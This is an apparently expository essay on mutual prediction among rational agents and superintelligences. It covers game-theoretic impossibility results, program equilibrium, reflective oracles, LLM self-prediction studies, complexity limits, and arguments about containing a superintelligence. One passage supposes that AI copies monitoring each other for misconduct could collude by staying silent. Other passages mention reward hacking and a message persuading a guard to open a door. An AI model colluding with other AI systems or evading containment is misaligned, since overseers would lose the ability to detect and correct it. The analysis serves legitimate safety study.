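In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young reached a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' prior beliefs or how they learn. They added the assumption that neither player knows the other's payoffs.

In their main example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for food and drink:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
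|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice-cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A still wants to match and B still wants to differ, but each player's tastes are private. For now, suppose they care only about that day's result.

Suppose that after ten days A notices B alternating between heads and tails and expects tails next. A will then play tails. But if B is good at predicting A, B will foresee this and play heads, so A's forecast will be wrong. Whenever both players choose a definite move, they can't both predict each other correctly and both make their best move, because A wants the pennies to match and B wants them to differ. Both forecasts can be accurate only if at least one player chooses at random.

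A rational player chooses at random only when both moves have exactly the same expected value. Suppose that buying a cone is as bad for B as losing £2, and buying a milk shake as bad as losing £3, while a coke is worth £1.50 to B and the chips are worth £1. If B thinks A will play heads with probability p, then B's two moves are equally good only if

−2p + 1(1 − p) = 1.5p − 3(1 − p)

This gives a p of 8/15, or about 53.3 per cent. B should definitely play heads if B thinks p is 53 per cent, and tails if B thinks it is 54 per cent.

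B's forecast would have to equal 8/15 exactly, and there is no reason it should. B can base the forecast only on its initial beliefs and on what has happened so far. Each day has four possible results, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after ten days, and B can have at most one forecast for each. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they exactly fit one of these forecasts is zero, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being one of a million numbers chosen in advance. B's tastes can't influence the forecast, because A doesn't know them and so can't act on them. The same argument applies on every later day, and to A as well as B.

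Both players therefore choose a definite move every day, and one of them loses. The loser's forecast must have been badly wrong. For example, if B loses after playing heads, then A also played heads, which B thought less than 53.3 per cent likely. Someone who really understood A would have given it 100 per cent.

### The theorem for patient players

The economist James Jordan had already used a similar argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to analyse, because they could follow elaborate patterns that involve no randomness and are sometimes predictable. Foster and Young's theorem covers them too. It assumes that:

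- Two players have directly opposed interests, apart from small differences in their payoffs, and every equilibrium of the underlying game uses all the available moves with some probability.
- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Each player learns only their own payoffs.
- They repeat the game for ever, see every move, and learn about each other only from those moves.
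- Both are perfectly rational, and value later payoffs less than earlier ones.

If the added amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts by assuming that both players learn to predict each other. There must be a long stretch of rounds in which both forecast well. Neither can expect to gain much during it, because one player's gain is roughly the other's loss, and each could about break even by tossing a coin. If either player strongly favoured one move, the other would foresee it and gain a lot. So both must be choosing at random throughout. This requires each to be exactly indifferent between, for example, playing heads a hundred times in a row and tails a hundred times in a row. Foster and Young show that the probability of payoffs that make this true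 is zero, as in the example with food and drink.

Here, "learn to predict" means that the average squared error of a player's forecasts shrinks to zero over time. A player who doesn't learn to predict can still forecast well on many days. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which could be a small fraction.

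The theorem also depends on the players learning only from moves. Two AI systems that could read each other's code, or prove to each other what they wanted, would not meet this condition. But rivals would often have good reason to keep such information private, since an opponent could exploit it.

Perfect rationality matters as well, because the proof needs players who respond to the tiniest difference between two options. A player who doesn't care about differences of less than a penny can choose at random between the options under a whole range of forecasts. In a later article, *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, Foster and Young studied players who are almost rational in this way. They form a hypothesis about their opponents, test it frequently against recent moves, and adopt a new one if it fails. Most of the time, their strategies are close to an equilibrium. So slightly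 less rational agents may predict each other better than perfectly rational ones.

### What an outside observer can see

Foster and Young point out that an observer may find regularities in a game whose players can't predict each other. One example comes from fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes the other will choose each move as often as before, and picks the best reply.

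Suppose A and B use this rule at matching pennies, and both start out thinking heads very slightly more likely. A plays heads once, then tails five times, then heads nine times, and so on, with each run four rounds longer than the last. After 50 runs, which take 4,950 rounds, A has played heads 49 per cent of the time. This is close to the equilibrium frequency, and each player thinks the other is about equally likely to play heads or tails next. But the last run was 197 rounds long, and an observer who had noticed the pattern could have predicted almost every move.

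The players miss the pattern because each assumes that the other has no memory, although both are responding to the whole history of play. A better learner would notice the long runs and exploit them, and the runs would then stop. In some games with more than two moves, even the average frequencies never settle. Nachbar describes cycles in these games that are obvious to an outside analyst but that the players fail to detect.

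People watching two superintelligences compete might therefore forecast some averages, even if neither competitor could predict the other's next move. These forecasts would help people prepare for many small losses, as an insurer does, but not for a single move that could kill them.

### Agents that want to agree

The impossibility results depend heavily on conflict. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash. If A expects B to keep left, A will keep left, and if B foresees this, B will keep left too, so both forecasts come true. Even a driver with a slight private preference for the right will keep left to avoid a collision. Mutual prediction can therefore work well between agents with shared interests. But the danger argument is about agents whose aims conflict, and those agents gain from hiding their next move.

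*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) used this difference to limit Nachbar's result. Nachbar's argument relies on what he calls an "evil twin", an opponent whose strategy does as much damage as possible to the player's own. A player who could learn to predict this twin would want to change strategy, so the original strategy was not a best reply in every situation the player might learn about. But in a game like the one with the drivers, the twin would have to keep crashing into the player, which hurts the twin as well. A player who expects the other to be rational can ignore this possibility. Norman proved that rational players can learn to predict each other in many such games, although the problem remains in matching pennies.

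Shared interests make agreement possible but don't guarantee it. Nachbar changes his example so that both players win when the pennies match. Each still believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a coin, and each plans to copy the other's first move for ever. If A starts with heads and B with tails, A plays tails and B plays heads in every later round. They never match, and each concludes that the other is tossing a coin.

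Two people in this position would probably talk to each other. Nachbar acknowledges this but leaves out communication because he wanted to know whether players could reach agreement through repeated play alone. Foster and Young also show that shared interests are not a complete safeguard if the players' private tastes can vary without limit. When normally distributed random amounts are added to the payoffs of any finite game, there is some probability, perhaps very small, that the players' interests will conflict so much that one of them never learns to predict the others.

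## Idealised agents that predict each other correctly

Ordinary learners fail to predict each other in some games, but theorists have designed idealised agents that succeed. Depending on the design, these agents read each other's code, share a special device, or predict their own actions.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses a move. The programs are in a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

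Suppose A and B play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without programs, both defect and get 1. Suppose both submit IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both then get 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so neither player gains by changing. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this equilibrium is very fragile. If A adds a comment to the code, the program works exactly as before, but the two programs' code no longer matches, so B's copy defects.

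*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced this comparison of code with mathematical proof. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows how a result in logic, Löb's theorem, gets them to cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument is:

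1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will, so if P is provable, P is true.
3. The formal system can prove this from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system will never prove that such a program cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a more realistic version, DupocBot, which searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two DupocBots also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. But two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so someone who knows only that both players are rational can't tell which equilibrium they will choose.

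Predicting an agent from its code also has to be feasible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness. These were short programs, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on numerical weights that are much harder to read.

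Access to each other's code isn't enough for two programs to predict each other's moves in matching pennies. If each program runs the other's code to find out its move, that code starts running the first program's code in turn, and so on, so neither ever finishes. Even if both reached a definite prediction, the program that was going to lose would switch its move, and the other's prediction would be wrong.

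### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, removed this contradiction with an imaginary device. In computer science, an oracle is a device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", and the program in question may consult the same oracle. It follows three rules:

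- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it can give either answer, and can choose between them at random.

The last rule matters when a program uses the oracle to check whether the program itself is more than 50 per cent likely to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. Answering yes 40 per cent of the time also fails, because the program then outputs 1 with a probability of 60 per cent, and the oracle should always answer yes. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50 per cent, which is the threshold at which the oracle may answer at random.

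The same thing happens in matching pennies. A wants the pennies to match, so A asks the oracle whether B is more than 50 per cent likely to play heads, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. B asks the same about A and does the opposite. Suppose A were more than 50 per cent likely to play heads. B would get the answer yes and always play tails. A would then get the answer no and always play tails, which contradicts the assumption. A similar contradiction follows if A is less than 50 per cent likely to play heads, or if B's probability of playing heads is anything but one half. The oracle must therefore answer both players at random, and each must play heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

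The oracle answers each question independently, so A can't use it to find out how B's coin will land. A learns the correct probability of each move B might make, but not which one B will make.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents choosing their best action in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle can therefore determine what the agents do. For the two drivers on a narrow road, one oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. If each driver consulted a different oracle, both could be certain of passing safely and then crash. The construction therefore assumes that separate agents have matching expectations, and how they come to have them is part of what the counterargument has to explain.

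### Learning what the others will do

Agents that have to learn each other's strategies need a grain of truth, and it is hard to write a list of possible strategies that guarantees one. Meulemans and colleagues describe the difficulty as a loop. If A adds B's missing best reply to its list, A's own best reply changes and may now be missing from B's list, and so on. Kalai and Lehrer's list of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma contained the players' best replies. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), the list loses this property if just tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added.

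Leike and colleagues constructed a list of strategies that avoids the loop. It contains every strategy a computer program could follow, along with the best replies of agents that assign some probability to every strategy on it. This works because the agents can consult a reflective oracle about one another. The strategies can be random, so an agent can learn that an opponent is tossing a coin.

An agent that predicts the other agents correctly may still make bad decisions if it doesn't know the rules of the game. If it thinks an action might cause a permanent loss, it may never try it, and so never learn that it was safe. To avoid this, Leike and colleagues used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. They proved that agents doing this come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, even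 in a game they didn't know at the start. But an agent that explores this way may also try an action that does cause a permanent loss.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, later said it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and choose the best reply to their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof. They found the result surprising because these players have no need to choose at random, yet they can end up close to equilibria that require randomness.

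This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, in which each player's private payoffs are random draws from a continuous range. The newer proofs cover games that a program can describe, and the probability that a program can calculate a number drawn from a continuous range is zero.

No one could build these agents exactly as described, because no program can do everything a reflective oracle does. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they approach the correct ones. The program can stop at any time and output its current answer, but it can't compute how far off that answer is.

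### Agents that predict their own actions

Most theories of learning agents treat an agent's own choices as separate from the world it tries to predict. Meulemans and colleagues dropped this separation. Their agents assign probabilities to whole "universes", each of which describes both the agent's behaviour and its environment. After acting, an agent updates its beliefs based on what it did and what it saw.

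This makes a difference when other agents are similar. Suppose an AI plays the prisoner's dilemma in the table above and knows that its opponent is a perfect copy. The copy will do whatever the AI does, so the AI gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The standard objection is that the AI's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and that defecting pays 1 more whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, has long been in dispute with causal decision theory, which counts only what the action brings about. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential view, and their agent cooperates only because of it.

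The agent doesn't need to be certain that it faces a copy. In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. With the payoffs above, an agent cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to be a copy. Suppose each starts by putting that probability at 10 per cent, and thinks that an unrelated opponent would have an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both defect at first. A copy would always make the same move, so each matching move raises the probability that the opponent is a copy. That probability is about 47 per cent after three rounds and 64 per cent after four, so both cooperate from the fifth round on.

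The outcome depends heavily on their initial beliefs. If each instead thought that one in five unrelated opponents would keep defecting for ever, the probability it assigned to facing a copy would never rise above about 36 per cent, and both would defect for ever. Their predictions would become accurate in both cases.

Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the probability w that an agent gives to a whole universe with the probabilities it gives to its own strategy and to its surroundings separately:

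similarity = log₂ [ w(universe) / (w(own strategy) × w(surroundings)) ]

Suppose an agent considers 1,024 strategies equally likely, both for itself and for its opponent. If it is certain that the two strategies are the same, each matching pair has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the similarity is 10 bits. If it treats them as unrelated, each pair has a probability of 1 in 1,024², and the similarity is zero. When the opponent really is a copy, the guaranteed limit on the agent's total prediction error falls from 20 bits to 10. The error itself may fall by less, because the limit can be much higher than the true error. If the agent were certain it faced a copy and was wrong, it would have no such limit.

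AI systems might be similar because developers built them from the same base model, or because the systems separately found the same solution to a problem. The theory also gives simpler universes a higher prior probability, and the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of the same complexity. The agents therefore give more weight to the possibility that others resemble them.

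### What the proofs require

The main convergence theorem covers an infinitely repeated game in which every agent sees every move and knows its own payoffs. Each agent's beliefs must contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and assign some probability to every possible history. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the agents' predictions of actual play then become accurate, and that each agent chooses the best action given its own beliefs. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, their play also approaches an equilibrium based on a shared account of how they are related.

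The guarantee becomes very weak when agents can't see everything or don't know their own payoffs, because almost any behaviour can then count as an equilibrium. Suppose two farmers could double their income with a new crop, but each is certain that planting it would ruin them. Each correctly predicts that both will keep planting the old crop, so neither discovers the mistake. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any set of strategies without randomness, some beliefs would make agents stick to them in this way.

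To show that agents with a grain of truth can exist, they designed a second imaginary device, the reflective universal inductor. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs, including programs that query the inductor itself. They proved that such a device exists mathematically, but every agent using it must have the same prior. Each agent can also query it only a limited number of times per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but they can assign arbitrary probabilities to the outputs of programs that never finish.

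### Foreseeing each other and foreseeing people

The constructions support the mutual-prediction counterargument by showing that the endless chain of "A expects B to expect A" can be resolved consistently. They don't show that real superintelligences would resolve it. Rivals built by different companies would have no reflective oracle and might not start with similar beliefs. Even the idealised agents may know only the probabilities of each other's moves when their interests conflict, as in matching pennies.

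The constructions are also little help in judging whether people could foresee anything. Leike and colleagues' list includes every strategy a program could follow. If a program could reproduce a person's behaviour, the idealised agents could learn to predict that person, within the limits set by chaos and missing data. But the person has no oracle and can't predict them in return. Leike and colleagues note that an agent learning in this way usually has to be more powerful than what it predicts.

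Suppose two superintelligent trading programs each foresee that the other will sell a share at noon, and both adjust their prices in advance. A pension fund that didn't foresee the sale could still lose a lot of money. Both programs might therefore be able to predict people who can't predict them.

An outsider who knows the game can sometimes work out the result anyway. Anyone who knows how the two ice-cream sellers' profits depend on their prices can calculate that both will charge £2. Such calculations fail if the agents have options the outsider doesn't know about, which is the situation the danger argument describes.

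Agents that predict each other well could be more dangerous to people, because they could cooperate without communicating. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects both do better if neither informs on the other than if both do. If a company uses one copy of an AI to report misconduct by another, each copy might reason that its own silence is evidence of the other's silence. If both then stayed silent, as each expected, the company would be surprised.

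### How well language models predict copies of themselves

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether existing AI models can do anything like this. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 language models play one-round games against copies of themselves. They told each model that its counterpart was the same model, and allowed no communication. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, 0 meant the pair did no better than in a low-payoff Nash equilibrium, and −1 meant the worst possible result.

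Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. The 11 smaller models, whose weights are public, were much less consistent. They usually did well when both players gained by choosing the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when both gained by choosing different ones, as when two people meeting in a corridor must step to different sides to pass. Even a model that predicted its copy perfectly would need some way to break the tie, such as a coin flip.

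The smaller models also played in teams, with four to six agents in each game. Sinishaw and colleagues left out the two larger models because of the cost. When each agent had three actions, most models did worse than the Nash equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. The researchers told every model that it faced a copy, so the scores don't show whether this information made any difference. A model might cooperate because its training favours cooperation.

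In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), some models were told that they faced an identical copy and others that they faced a person. When the goal was to give different answers, models that expected a copy discussed randomising more often than models in the main experiment, which knew only that they faced another language model. Randomising is sensible against a copy because two models that think the same way would probably otherwise give the same answer.

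An agent that predicts its copy by predicting itself needs to know how it behaves, and language models seem to be poor at this. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 model configurations on nine tests, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared this behaviour with several kinds of prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track it at all:

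| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| What the model says about itself, given a description of the test | 0.04 |
| What the model says about itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 |
| What the model says about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| What other models say about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

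The models' predictions about themselves seem to reflect a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, with little information about how each model differs from it. The models also described themselves too favourably, reporting less harmful behaviour than they predicted for AI agents in general. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

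Other experiments give conflicting results on whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage in self-prediction. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when the other models were stronger. Similarity between models might explain some of this conflict. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by Song and colleagues argued that models predict similar models better, and that a model's advantage in predicting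 itself is just the extreme case of this.

The best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's table requires only measurements of other models, so people can use it too. It worked very well for tendencies that the models shared, such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), where the correlation was 0.89. But it failed on a test of whether agents broke rules, where the models differed much more and the correlation was −0.09. A superintelligence that behaved unlike earlier systems would be similarly hard to predict from measurements of those systems.

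## Limits set by complexity and computation

Researchers can improve their forecasts by measuring more systems, but some limits apply to any forecasting program, even one with unlimited data, memory and time. These limits arise because the system being forecast can itself be a program that contains a copy of the forecaster.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million bits that alternates between 1 and 0 has a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings of any given length can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string.

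Entropy measures a forecaster's uncertainty, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single object and doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. It varies with the programming language used, but by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Statements about complexity therefore leave out this constant, which matters little when the numbers are large.

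In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg used this measure to work out how complex a predictor has to be. He treated what is being predicted as an endless sequence of bits. For an agent, these might record whether it acts (1) or waits (0) each minute. A sequence is computable if some program generates it. A computable predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always outputs a guess at the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, storage and data, so anything they can't do is also beyond real forecasters.

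He first proved that every computable sequence has a predictor hardly more complex than the sequence itself. The predictor contains the program that generates the sequence. After seeing n bits, it runs that program to produce n + 1 bits and outputs the last one. This result is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't have the program.

A predictor can also be far simpler than what it predicts. For example, a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes about half a million mistakes and then no more. A complicated agent can therefore be easy to predict once it settles into a simple habit.

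### A sequence that does the opposite

No predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor, Legg constructed a sequence that it guesses wrong at every step. Each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor guesses from the bits before it.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie:

1. It has seen nothing, which is a tie, so it guesses 0. The sequence starts with 1.
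2. It has seen one 1, so it guesses 1. The next bit is 0.
3. It has seen one 1 and one 0, so it guesses 0. The next bit is 1.

The sequence keeps alternating, and the majority predictor is wrong every time. The pattern is easy to spot, and a predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last bit would predict it correctly. But that predictor would fail on an endless run of 1s, where the majority predictor would get every bit right after the first.

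The opposing sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it is the predictor with a short instruction to flip each guess. If the predictor gives probabilities, the program can add whichever bit the predictor gave the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss. Reflective oracles avoid this problem, but no program can do everything they do.

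This led Legg to his main result, that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Suppose a predictor of 1,000 bits could learn every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 bits. Its opposing sequence has a complexity of only slightly more than 1,000 bits, so the predictor would have to be able to learn it, but the predictor gets every bit of it wrong.

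Predictors of about the required complexity exist. One runs every program of up to n bits, discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far, and uses one that remains to make its prediction. To determine when to stop waiting for slow programs, it needs a built-in count of the programs that keep producing output forever. That count takes about n bits to write down, which accounts for the predictor's complexity.

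Someone could have a very powerful predictor and be unable to prove how powerful it is. Legg proved that every consistent formal system of mathematics has a complexity limit. For any level above that limit, no one can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He estimated that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems.

### Computing time matters more than program length

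These results apply to programs that must predict every sequence of a given complexity. A forecaster who cares about one superintelligence doesn't need such a program, so the results don't show that the forecaster's program must be as complex as the superintelligence. Legg also showed that the sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute, so no real agent could produce one.

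He described a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can generate the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps whenever n is large enough. Even an agent that uses 10¹⁸ computing steps per action meets this condition from its 66th action onwards.

After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows one whose output matches those bits. After 50 bits, this takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or about 160,000 years on a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second. The predictor doesn't try a program until it has seen at least as many bits as the program contains. If the shortest program for an agent's behaviour has a billion bits, the predictor might need a billion observations and a number of steps with about 600 million digits. So the obstacle to predicting real agents is computing time and the number of observations, rather than the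 length of the forecaster's program.

*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) constructs a "superpredictor" that does as well in the long run as every primitive-recursive predictor, on any sequence. A program is primitive recursive if the number of times each loop will repeat is fixed before the loop starts. Such programs always finish, though some take an extremely long time. The superpredictor adds primitive-recursive predictors one by one from a numbered list and averages their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have made fewer errors.

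Predictor number 100, for example, joins after 5,050 bits. After a million bits, the superpredictor's expected number of errors is at most about 15,000 higher than predictor 100's, a difference of 1.5 per cent of the bits. After 100 million bits, the difference is at most 0.1 per cent. This guarantee holds even if the sequence contains unpredictable noise, which Legg's short predictor can't handle.

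Legg's limit still holds. Leshem gives a version for predictors that output probabilities. Each of them will on average get at least a third of the bits wrong on some computable sequence that another predictor gets entirely right. The superpredictor has such a sequence too, but no primitive-recursive program can generate it. Leshem notes that a trained language model with fixed weights and a bounded amount of computation per answer counts as primitive recursive. If a primitive-recursive program generated all of an agent's behaviour, with no outside influence, the superpredictor's error rate would fall towards zero, because the agent couldn't run the superpredictor in order to do the opposite. But Leshem puts no limit on how long the superpredictor would take, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

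### The avoider

Four decades before Legg, the philosopher Michael Scriven described a human version of the opposite-doing sequence in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined a rational person who wants above all to falsify any prediction of their choice. This avoider has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies before choosing. If the information implied that the avoider would choose tea, the avoider would discover this and choose coffee, making the prediction false. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain an error or imply nothing about the choice.

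Scriven's claim is stronger than the familiar point that someone can defy a prediction they have heard. The avoider can reproduce the prediction without hearing it, so keeping it secret doesn't help. Nor can the predictor succeed by foreseeing the defiance and reversing the prediction, because the avoider will reproduce whatever prediction the predictor finally settles on.

An agent trying to avoid prediction could instead choose at random, like a player with a mixed strategy. With n equally likely options, the predictor would then be right one time in n. Reproducing the prediction and then doing something else is therefore much better than choosing at random when there are two options, but only slightly better when there are a hundred.

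Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider can both have enough computing time to finish. Suppose each has to reproduce all of the other's calculations and then work for another hour. If the avoider has 10 hours of computing time, the predictor needs 11, but if the predictor has 11, the avoider needs 12, so they can never both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider can't learn the prediction in time to defy it.

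For any predictor, some possible avoider can defeat it, but it doesn't follow that one avoider can defeat every predictor. Legg's result has the same form. Each predictor has a sequence it fails to predict, but other predictors can get that sequence right. An avoider with unlimited computing power would defeat every predictor with limited computing power. Lewis and Richardson replied that if an avoider could be unlimited, a predictor could be too, and their calculations might then never end.

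A superintelligence would usually have more computing power than the people trying to predict it. But people could offset that advantage by limiting the hardware or time it has for a decision, or by basing their forecast on information it doesn't have. The agent also has to want to defy the forecast. Scriven accepted that a rational and benevolent person can be predictable even when they know the prediction.

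### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find a single method for determining which will happen for any program and any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. If someone had a checker that was always right, they could write a program that ran the checker on the program's own code and then did the opposite, looping for ever if the answer was "halts" and stopping if it was "runs for ever". The checker's answer about that program would be wrong in either case.

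In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it will ever print the number 7. Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about how the code is written, such as how many lines it has.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used these results to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They imagined a checker that takes a program and the state of the world and decides whether running the program would harm people. Their proof uses a program that runs another program and then harms people if, and only if, that other program halts. A checker that could always decide whether such a program is harmful could also solve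 the halting problem, which is impossible. To extend this to a superintelligence, they assumed that it could run any program and that the world could present it with any input.

Someone relying on an imperfect checker might wait forever for an answer. Alfonseca's co-author Iyad Rahwan says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that people would not know whether the containment program was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI.

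Jaime Sevilla and John Burden replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They pointed out that the proof concerns a checker that must work for every possible program, whereas people want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

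Sevilla and Burden also disputed the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. They argued that it wouldn't need to do so to solve the problems people care about, and that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, but has reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

Their reply is correct about the logic, and Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of it by accepting that a checker might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate. They also note that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. But they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Existing methods for proving that software is correct work only on restricted kinds of program and input, whereas a superintelligence would respond to the state of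 the whole world.

The halting problem rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program as safe or harmful, but not one that sometimes returns "don't know". People who ran only programs that had been proven safe would never run a harmful one, provided their definition of harm was right. They would also reject some harmless programs.

People can also enforce a limit on a program without predicting what it will do. An operating system can block every program from changing certain files by checking each request as it arrives. CSER mentions that researchers have proved an operating system correct, so such a barrier can be very reliable. But it stops only harms that require a forbidden request. It would not stop a message that persuades a guard to open the door, because the system would treat the message as ordinary text.

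### Processes with no shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps much faster than computing every step. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines this by the resources a forecaster needs. From almost any starting state, forecasts made with a fixed amount of computation become useless as they extend further ahead. Someone with a faster computer can still get the answer early. If an agent takes an hour to reach a decision, a machine ten times as fast could simulate it in six minutes.

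The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes make complex systems so hard for people to understand. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, objected that people rarely need every detail. They tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

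Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that the blocks would follow exactly. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata.

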